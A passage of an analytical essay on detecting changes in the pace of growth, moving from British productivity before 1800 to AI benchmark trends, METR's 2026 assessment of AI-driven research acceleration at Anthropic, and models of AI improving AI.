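They estimate α partly from the Black Death, which reduced the population for reasons unrelated to productivity. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population, and real wages rose substantially. By 1630, the population had recovered and wages had fallen, so both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, wages would have been higher for the same population. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which the earlier inverse relation between them could not explain.

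They conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600, grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and grew by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. All versions of the paper put the start of growth at 1600, but the growth rates and the date of the second break have changed. The 2021 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gives 4% a decade until 1810 and then a rapid acceleration. Another early version gives 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% from 1770.

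The estimated size of the second break also depends on whether land's share in production is allowed to change. Steam power made land less important, so Bouscasse and colleagues let its share fall after 1760. If they hold the share constant, they get a much larger break in 1810, because the decline in land's importance then appears as a change in productivity.

Economists thus dated the break more than 400 years after it happened, and other researchers still disagree about the date. A traditional view puts the start of growth around 1800, while one reconstruction of British output per person shows slow growth from 1270. The new growth was hard to detect partly because it was so slow at first. Productivity growing by 2% a decade takes about 350 years to double, and plague had changed wages far more than that growth could in a lifetime.

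Thomas Malthus published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798, as the regime it described was ending. He argued that whenever wages rose above subsistence, population would grow and push them back down. Recent experience seemed to support this, since real wages had stagnated for most of the eighteenth century while population grew quickly. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate, however, that productivity had already been rising for two centuries, and that its growth rate more than doubled within about a dozen years of the essay. Real wages rose sharply after 1800.

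The relation Malthus described existed but was weak. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real income raised population growth by only three to six percentage points a decade, and that the population took over a century to recover half of its losses from a plague. A contemporary would have needed many decades of good data to notice such a slow response weakening further, and Britain held its first census in 1801, three years after Malthus's essay appeared.

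## Whether measured AI progress has changed pace

AI developers publish benchmark scores with almost every model they release, so there is plenty of data to test for a break. But a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the best models usually get nearly all of them right within a year or two. A record long enough to show a break has to combine many benchmarks or use tasks that range from trivial to very hard.

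### A bend in April 2024

Ho and colleagues joined benchmarks together. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score for AI models, and it assumes that

score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models can be compared even if they were evaluated on different benchmarks, as long as scores from other models link those benchmarks. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65.

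They then fitted a line with one bend to the record-setting models. The best fit put the bend in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 afterwards. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the doubling they required to call a change an acceleration.

In their simulations of this rule, noise affected detection far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection about four times slower, while an eightfold speed-up was no easier to detect than a doubling. When the simulated progress was steady, the false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%. A ratio of 1.95 from such a method is therefore weak evidence of acceleration by itself.

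The scores of individual models suggest that part of the bend comes from a lull. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, capability rose by about 0.15 units a year, less than half the average rate before the bend. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, released in August 2025, it rose by about 0.7 a year. The lull may be why the bend comes five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Companies train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, and every model that set a record after October 2024 was one of them.

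### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead uses tasks of very different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals first do most of the tasks, and METR measures difficulty by how long they take. For each AI model, METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to this human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, which models usually finish several times faster.

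In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

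The doubling time is shorter in later periods with both sets of tasks. But changing the tasks made progress since 2023 look about a fifth faster, mainly because the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

These figures agree well with the ECI. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting ECI scores into time horizons gives doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months for their two slopes. This only partly confirms the figures, because the two records cover many of the same models and similar kinds of work.

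In November, METR published its most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the time horizon has reached about a working week with models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. That is much faster than the original seven months but no faster than the 89 days METR estimated in January for progress since 2024. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but if progress had kept accelerating since 2024, the doubling time should now be well below 89 days.

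### What the horizon leaves out

The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. A steadily improving model would therefore pass through that range quickly. By METR's revised estimates, the best time horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023 and 60 minutes by February 2025, so models crossed this range at about the time of the apparent break.

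This probably explains some of the acceleration in 2024, but it can't explain why the fast pace continued. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, and GPT-5 in August, the horizon rose from 60 to 214 minutes, doubling every 89 days. That entire rise was above the easy range. The bend in the ECI also does not depend on human times.

Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's January set had times from human attempts, and METR warned in May 2026 that time horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons much more than their growth rate. An error as large as the typical difference between people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the growth rate stays the same if all horizons are wrong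 by the same factor. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have used more skilled people for harder tasks, which could also bias the doubling time, but this has not been tested.

Whether progress appears to have changed pace may also depend on the choice of a 50% success rate. A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons* (2026) thought that the 80% horizon had risen quickly until OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025 and then returned to roughly its earlier rate of growth. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success but one hour at 80%.

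METR's tasks are mostly software work that a computer can score. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that METR has found exponential trends in other areas too, including science and autonomous driving. In the November update, METR also tried tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance on these tasks was low, but there are no earlier results to compare it with, so it could still be rising quickly.

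### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI compared eight formulas for the trend by how well each predicted later data. In these formulas, y is the capability score, t is time, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Changes once, possibly with a jump in level |
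| Bent line | Straight, with at most one bend | Changes once, or not at all |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

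The four measures were the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means a constant doubling time.

The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, and the reasoning split predicted them best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The straight line predicted best only for WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because WeirdML gives models no external tools and only five attempts to submit working code, conditions that recent training has not targeted. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real break.

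Forecasts depend heavily on which curve is correct. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 100-fold in two years. If progress starts at that pace but its speed doubles each year, the horizon will grow about 22,000-fold. The reasoning split implies the first outcome, because a new method raised the level and the slope once, and nothing in the curve makes the slope rise again. It therefore describes a break without a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

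Although one model predicted best, several curves with a continually rising pace did almost as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The split also does not show which new method was responsible, because companies began using more computing power to answer each question, and more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), at about the time they introduced reasoning models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, which dominate all three measures that accelerated.

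### Whether reasoning will level off

The gains from a single new method might also run out. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-shaped curve fits METR's data as well as an exponential does. They fitted such a curve in February 2026 and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was in June 2025.

They also proposed a model with two components:

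horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability)

In the fitted model, each ability follows its own S-shaped curve. The fit places the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and projected the one for reasoning ability for June 2026. The model multiplies the abilities together, so the total can keep growing roughly exponentially when one ability starts rising as another slows. A product of several such curves provably behaves this way until the last component levels off, after which continued growth depends on another breakthrough.

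A single S-shaped curve fits METR's data much better than an exponential when the error is measured in minutes. But a 20% error is 28 minutes for GPT-5 and about one minute for the first GPT-4, so the fit depends almost entirely on the last few models. METR objects that an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential before growth slows, and that tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

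Results from 2026 count strongly against the fitted curves. An S-shaped curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best horizon in mid-2025 was around 100 minutes on the original tasks, so the single curve implies a ceiling of little more than three hours. The two-component model allows a longer horizon because it stays close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until July 2026, when the longest horizon in the data would have grown to about six hours. Reasoning ability would then be about halfway to its ceiling, so the horizon could roughly double again, to about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 had already reached that level in February, and GPT-6 Astra later reached about 40 hours.

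Ge and colleagues offered their model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. The broader idea could still be right, since reasoning could level off at a higher ceiling or be giving way to a newer method. However, if anyone can rescue the model after a failed forecast by adding another component, it can't predict when growth will end. Moore's law also continued after each method behind it reached its limits.

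*METR Time Horizons* gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. While reinforcement learning used only a small share of training compute, companies could increase the amount very quickly. Once the share is large, compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total compute, so the essay forecast that doubling times would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. The latest figure of 3.6 months suggests that this slowdown had not happened by late 2026.

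### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, results from a new model briefly suggested that progress had accelerated further. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, from public and internal benchmarks. Its models' scores had followed a straight line until Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 8 points above Opus 4.6 after only two months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two Anthropic estimates of how much the trend had steepened.

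| Where the break falls | AECI points a year before | AECI points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break by one model more than doubles the estimated acceleration. The slope before the break barely changes because many models determine it, but the slope after the break depends on very few. Over two months, a 2-point error in one score changes the slope by 12 points a year. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were also close to the old line, so an earlier break mixes ordinary progress with the jump in the later period. Neither break date came from a prior prediction.

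Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored near the old trend. Whether this is evidence of a return to that trend depends on which models an analyst includes. A series of record-setting models would omit Opus 4.7 because it scored below Mythos Preview, but including it in a series of all main releases would lower the new slope.

Todd thinks Mythos Preview was most likely a fluke, a case of Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute. Its price was about five times as high, which suggests a much larger model. When outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale, Mythos Preview was roughly on the existing industry trend. Anthropic's index may give more weight to coding and long independent tasks, so both results could be right.

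*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also projected what would happen if the jump marked a lasting new pace, though it considered this unlikely. The time horizon would start at 87 hours in April, double every month and pass 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. Even a speed-up of 1.86, starting from Opus 4.6's horizon of roughly 12 hours, would have produced a horizon of over 200 hours by September. The horizon in METR's November update was about 40 hours, far below both figures, so the jump did not become the new trend for public models.

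### Choosing experiments

TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, shows a later break in a narrower skill: choosing experiments and learning from the results. The AI model being tested acts as the researcher and describes each experiment. A second model, the same in every test, writes and runs the code, so programming ability has little effect on the comparison. The test has eight machine-learning problems, and each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 AI models and recruited 24 human experts, using the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard.

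The main measure is the compute multiplier. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the multiplier is 2. The multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) for Claude Opus 5.5. A test for a break in the trend at an unknown date found one on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before that date and has doubled every 3 months since.

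By contrast, the final scores from the same attempts double every 14.6 months, with no significant break. The difference partly reflects diminishing returns to computing. Suppose an expert makes 80% of the total improvement in the first 10 hours and needs another 30 for the rest. A model that ends at the 80% level has a multiplier of only 0.25, because the expert got there in a quarter of the time. A model that matches the expert's final score has a multiplier of 1, which is four times as high, although its score is only a quarter higher. A steady rise in scores can therefore look like a sharp acceleration in the multiplier as models approach expert level.

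The multiplier may still be the more useful number for forecasting AI research, since computing power for experiments is scarce. The break also seems specific to this skill. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points of ECI before December 2025 and with every 4.6 points afterwards, so faster general progress cannot explain the break.

However, the problems are small and easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant. They also examined 540 solutions and found no genuinely new components. The human experts' final solutions contained none either.

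### Discoveries outside the laboratory

If AI has become much more capable, we might expect the rate of real discoveries to rise too. In an August 2026 METR study, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Cunningham and Rush looked for changes in slope around January 2026 in public records of security flaws, mathematics and algorithms. They used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and warn that mistakes probably remain.

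Security shows by far the clearest change.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

In the records, AI is credited with finding many of the additional flaws in cURL and OpenSSL but only 1.3% of Microsoft's flaws in 2026, perhaps because many reports do not mention AI use. The number of more severe flaws generally grew less. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew by 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for all disclosed flaws, though exploitation can lag disclosure by months or years. Companies have also spent heavily on finding flaws, and Anthropic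 alone offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview to find and fix them. Some of the rise may therefore come from more research effort rather than higher research productivity.

In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush found a likely but smaller acceleration. New papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a count of papers doesn't measure their value. The mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems is a better test. Mathematicians had resolved just under two a year since 2019. In the first eight months of 2026, they and AI systems resolved two more and half of another, and AI contributed to one and a half of these. That sample is too small to establish a lasting rise.

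They found no clear acceleration in any of seven records of algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change in pace. Progress in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible has been regular since September 2025, after eight slow months, but the five contributions credited to AI account for little of the total gain.

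This is the most puzzling of the three results because growth models of AI depend on algorithmic efficiency, which these records come closer to measuring than capability scores do. But most of the records concern other kinds of software, and AI companies have good reason to keep their own improvements secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

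## How much of the faster pace comes from AI doing AI research

Suppose a company's AI models start to improve twice as fast. If a new training method is the cause, the pace may drop again once the company has used up the method's gains. If the cause is more chips, the pace lasts only while spending on them can keep growing. But if AI systems did the extra research, the better models they helped build can do even more, and the pace might keep rising with no further help from outside. The first year of data could look the same in all three cases.

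In the growth equations, this is a question about k, the percentage by which research effort rises when technology improves by one per cent. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Anyone who accepts that progress sped up but doubts the first link should think the third has strengthened, with the same effort producing more progress, unless an unusual burst of hiring raised research effort.

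### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

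METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and the team was not unanimous.

The published part of the case rests mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about how task difficulty varies. METR's alternative analyses give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fit about equally well.

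When METR pooled models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

After Claude Mythos Preview in April, it was unclear whether Anthropic's trend had jumped once or steepened. Scores from unreleased models, which METR dated by the day most employees could use them, made a steeper trend look more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models raised the estimated slope from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old one, and that public models alone still fit a single jump. The trend may also have done both. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models and found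 that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well. That slope is about 25 points a year, compared with 29 in METR's fit.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Algorithmic progress is the growth of A in the idea production equation, so modellers are missing the number the equation needs. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain quite unsure how to read it.

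METR also gives reasons it could be wrong. The true acceleration could be larger if full automation is closer than it looks. It could be smaller if causes other than AI contributed more, or if Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of hard questions. Nearly all the evidence concerns tasks with a clear right answer, so gains on open-ended work might be much smaller.

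METR also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies if it criticises redactions.

### A guess of 80 per cent

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. Brinsa reports that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more.

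If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. This is hard to reconcile with a steady pace since October 2025. If other factors caused much of the increase at first and AI causes most of it now, then either the pace has been rising within the year or the other factors faded just as AI's contribution grew. Both are possible, since gains from a new method do run out, but a handful of models is too few to show which happened.

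In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes a rival cause for the faster pace, large-scale reasoning training. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the public capability index rose from 6 points a year to 14 when reasoning models arrived. Nostalgebraist observes that this change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training a year later.

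This account would also explain why the pooled estimate is only 1.4, because the baseline already includes OpenAI's faster phase. It is probably the best public argument against METR's 80%. It does less to explain why researchers describe such a change in their daily work, and METR already acknowledges that other causes mattered in late 2025. From here, one new training method would give a steeper but still straight line, while growing AI labour should make the line bend upwards.

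### Anthropic's "twice as fast" threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a similar question. According to the summary of the July 2026 version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses a threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

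Anthropic's public statements have moved closer to saying that AI has doubled the speed of its research. In April it described the effect of AI as well short of a doubling. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version of the August document put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

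Cotra thinks it has already done so. That seems likely but not certain, because the policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate, whereas METR compared it with the average since March 2024. If that average includes a slow stretch, twice the average could be less than twice the fastest sustained rate. In any case, a range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to establish whether the number is above or below 2, as the rule requires.

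### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, uses a three-step calculation to argue that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

The first step separates algorithms from chips. Capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply the whole speed-up. If each used to supply half of the growth, doubling the overall growth rate requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it. The step also assumes that each AECI point represents the same percentage gain in effective compute.

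Next comes labour. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that

algorithmic progress = constant × √(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra compute, a two- to threefold rise in algorithmic progress takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Human staff still grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, the labour required would be roughly ten times what people would supply alone, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less. The figure means each researcher working ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate one another's work.

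The answer depends heavily on the starting number. The table shows the results of the first two steps for METR's various estimates, assuming that AI caused the whole speed-up and that algorithms previously supplied half of all growth.

| Pace of capability growth | Algorithmic progress | Labour required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (METR's low figure) | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
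| 1.9 times (AECI) | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 3 times (METR's high figure) | 5 times | 25 times |

If AI caused only 80% of the rise to 1.9, the labour figure drops to between 4 and 6, depending on how the other causes combine with AI.

The square root is the most doubtful part. Some economists think experiments limit progress so much that extra labour achieves little. Davidson argues that events have ruled out the strong form of that view, because labour sped up, compute did not, and progress still roughly doubled. This argument holds only if METR's attribution is right, since a new training method could also have raised progress without more compute. Davidson thinks a compute bottleneck could still appear later. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but the details are redacted.

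### What eight times as much code is worth

Code is much easier to count than research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what this implies about how much research each person gets done. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, then in the simplest model their research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

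That model fixes how easily code can substitute for other work, but the productivity gain hardly changes when Kwa varies this. If code substitutes poorly, researchers will have moved time from coding to other work, and only a 23-fold gain in coding speed could explain eight times as much code. The freed time still makes them 2.75 times as productive. If code substitutes well, they will have moved time into coding, so a 4.8-fold gain in coding speed is enough to explain the extra code, and they become 2.9 times as productive.

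It is harder to tell whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 after correcting for the middle of that range and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code. People also write programs they would not have written before, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and says that others at METR disagree.

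According to an October 2026 Infobae article on Anthropic's share filing, daily code per engineer had risen to more than 45 times its 2024 level by the third quarter. Kwa's formula converts a 45-fold increase into a 6.7-fold gain, but the result is no longer robust, because the same two assumptions about substitution now give gains of 3.7-fold and 12-fold. The next table starts from the simple version of Kwa's formula and runs Cotra's first two steps backwards.

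| Quarter | Code per person | Research per person | Implied pace of capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Second quarter 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Third quarter 2026 | 45 times | 6.7 times | 1.8 times |

The last row uses a slightly different baseline, and all four rows ignore AI's help outside coding and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Even so, the first row fits METR's judgement that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the faster pace of late 2025. The last row is consistent with AI being the main cause now, but a fivefold increase in code within one quarter could also consist largely of nearly worthless code. METR warned in July 2026 that code output is difficult to map to research productivity.

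A little evidence also comes from outside the AI companies. Epoch AI examined OpenAI's public repository for Codex, its coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. By these estimates, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude did 26% of the old workload instantly and helped with nothing else, people would get through that workload only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a tenfold gain would therefore have to come from the work people still lead. Part of the rise since February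 may also be new work that nobody would have done without Claude.

### Why researchers misjudge their own speed

In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. Cotra notes that this agrees well with the tenfold estimate. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and past experience supports that caution.

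In the same early-2025 trial, METR randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Afterwards the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of the error to inexperience with the tools, which hardly applies to Anthropic's staff in 2026. The models are also far better now, but the trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

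METR later found that it could not repeat the measurement because developers had become too attached to AI to work without it. Their reluctance is some evidence of a real gain. It also means any new trial would tend to lose the people and tasks AI helps most, and so understate the effect.

In a survey METR reported in May 2026, the median gain participants gave for the speed of their work with AI was 3 times, but the gain in its value was only 1.4 to 2 times. The gain in speed is larger because people use AI on the tasks it speeds up most, including some that weren't worth doing before. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

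Anthropic's own surveys have had further problems. METR reviewed one from the company's February 2026 risk report and criticised its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In another survey, 4 of 18 respondents thought that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the software around it. One changed answer would move that result by more than five percentage points.

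The change in reported gains might be more reliable than their size. Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output in March. If people exaggerated by the same factor in both months, the twelvefold gain reported in October would mean that the real gain tripled. But the questions and respondents differed, and one figure is a median and the other an average.

### Different laboratories or different measures

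Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) describes a Google DeepMind report that, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

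OpenAI's evidence falls in between. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, reports that researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but warns that overall progress is unlikely to speed up as much. OpenAI released more data in November, which Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads as evidence against METR's conclusion. Code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. Since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, a large effect at one company should be visible at the other.

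The flat count is a problem for anyone who equates code with research. It is less of a problem for Cotra's model, in which scarce computing power limits the number of experiments and better labour improves the choice of experiments.

The companies may really differ, since Anthropic could have better coding agents or have reorganised its work around them sooner. But they also measure different things, so none of their headline figures are directly comparable. Google counts the code changes that need human help, while Anthropic counts research work that Claude leads under human supervision. Their capability indices also use different internal tests. METR's pooled estimate of 1.4 suggests that some of Anthropic's 1.9 is specific to Anthropic's progress or its index.

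On 29 November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. His remark and the October report could both be true of the same months, though they seem to conflict. The report compares the pace with the past, while a remark about what drove the gains compares it with what would have happened without AI. Kavukcuoglu may also have been talking about newer models than the report covered, and an executive promoting fast releases has reason to give AI generous credit.

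In a semi-endogenous model, a company could owe much of its progress to AI and still measure no acceleration. Suppose research effort has to double every year to keep progress steady, but hiring raises it by only 50%. AI then has to make the enlarged staff a third more productive each year just to keep the index on its old trend, and without AI progress would have slowed.

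## Models of AI improving AI, and what they carry over from the past

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace describes the past year. A forecast needs a model of the feedback loop in which better AI leads to more research, which leads to better AI. Researchers have built several such models since 2023. Each takes some of its constants from years when people did nearly all the research, and its forecasts depend heavily on those constants.

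### Effective compute and the share of tasks AI can do

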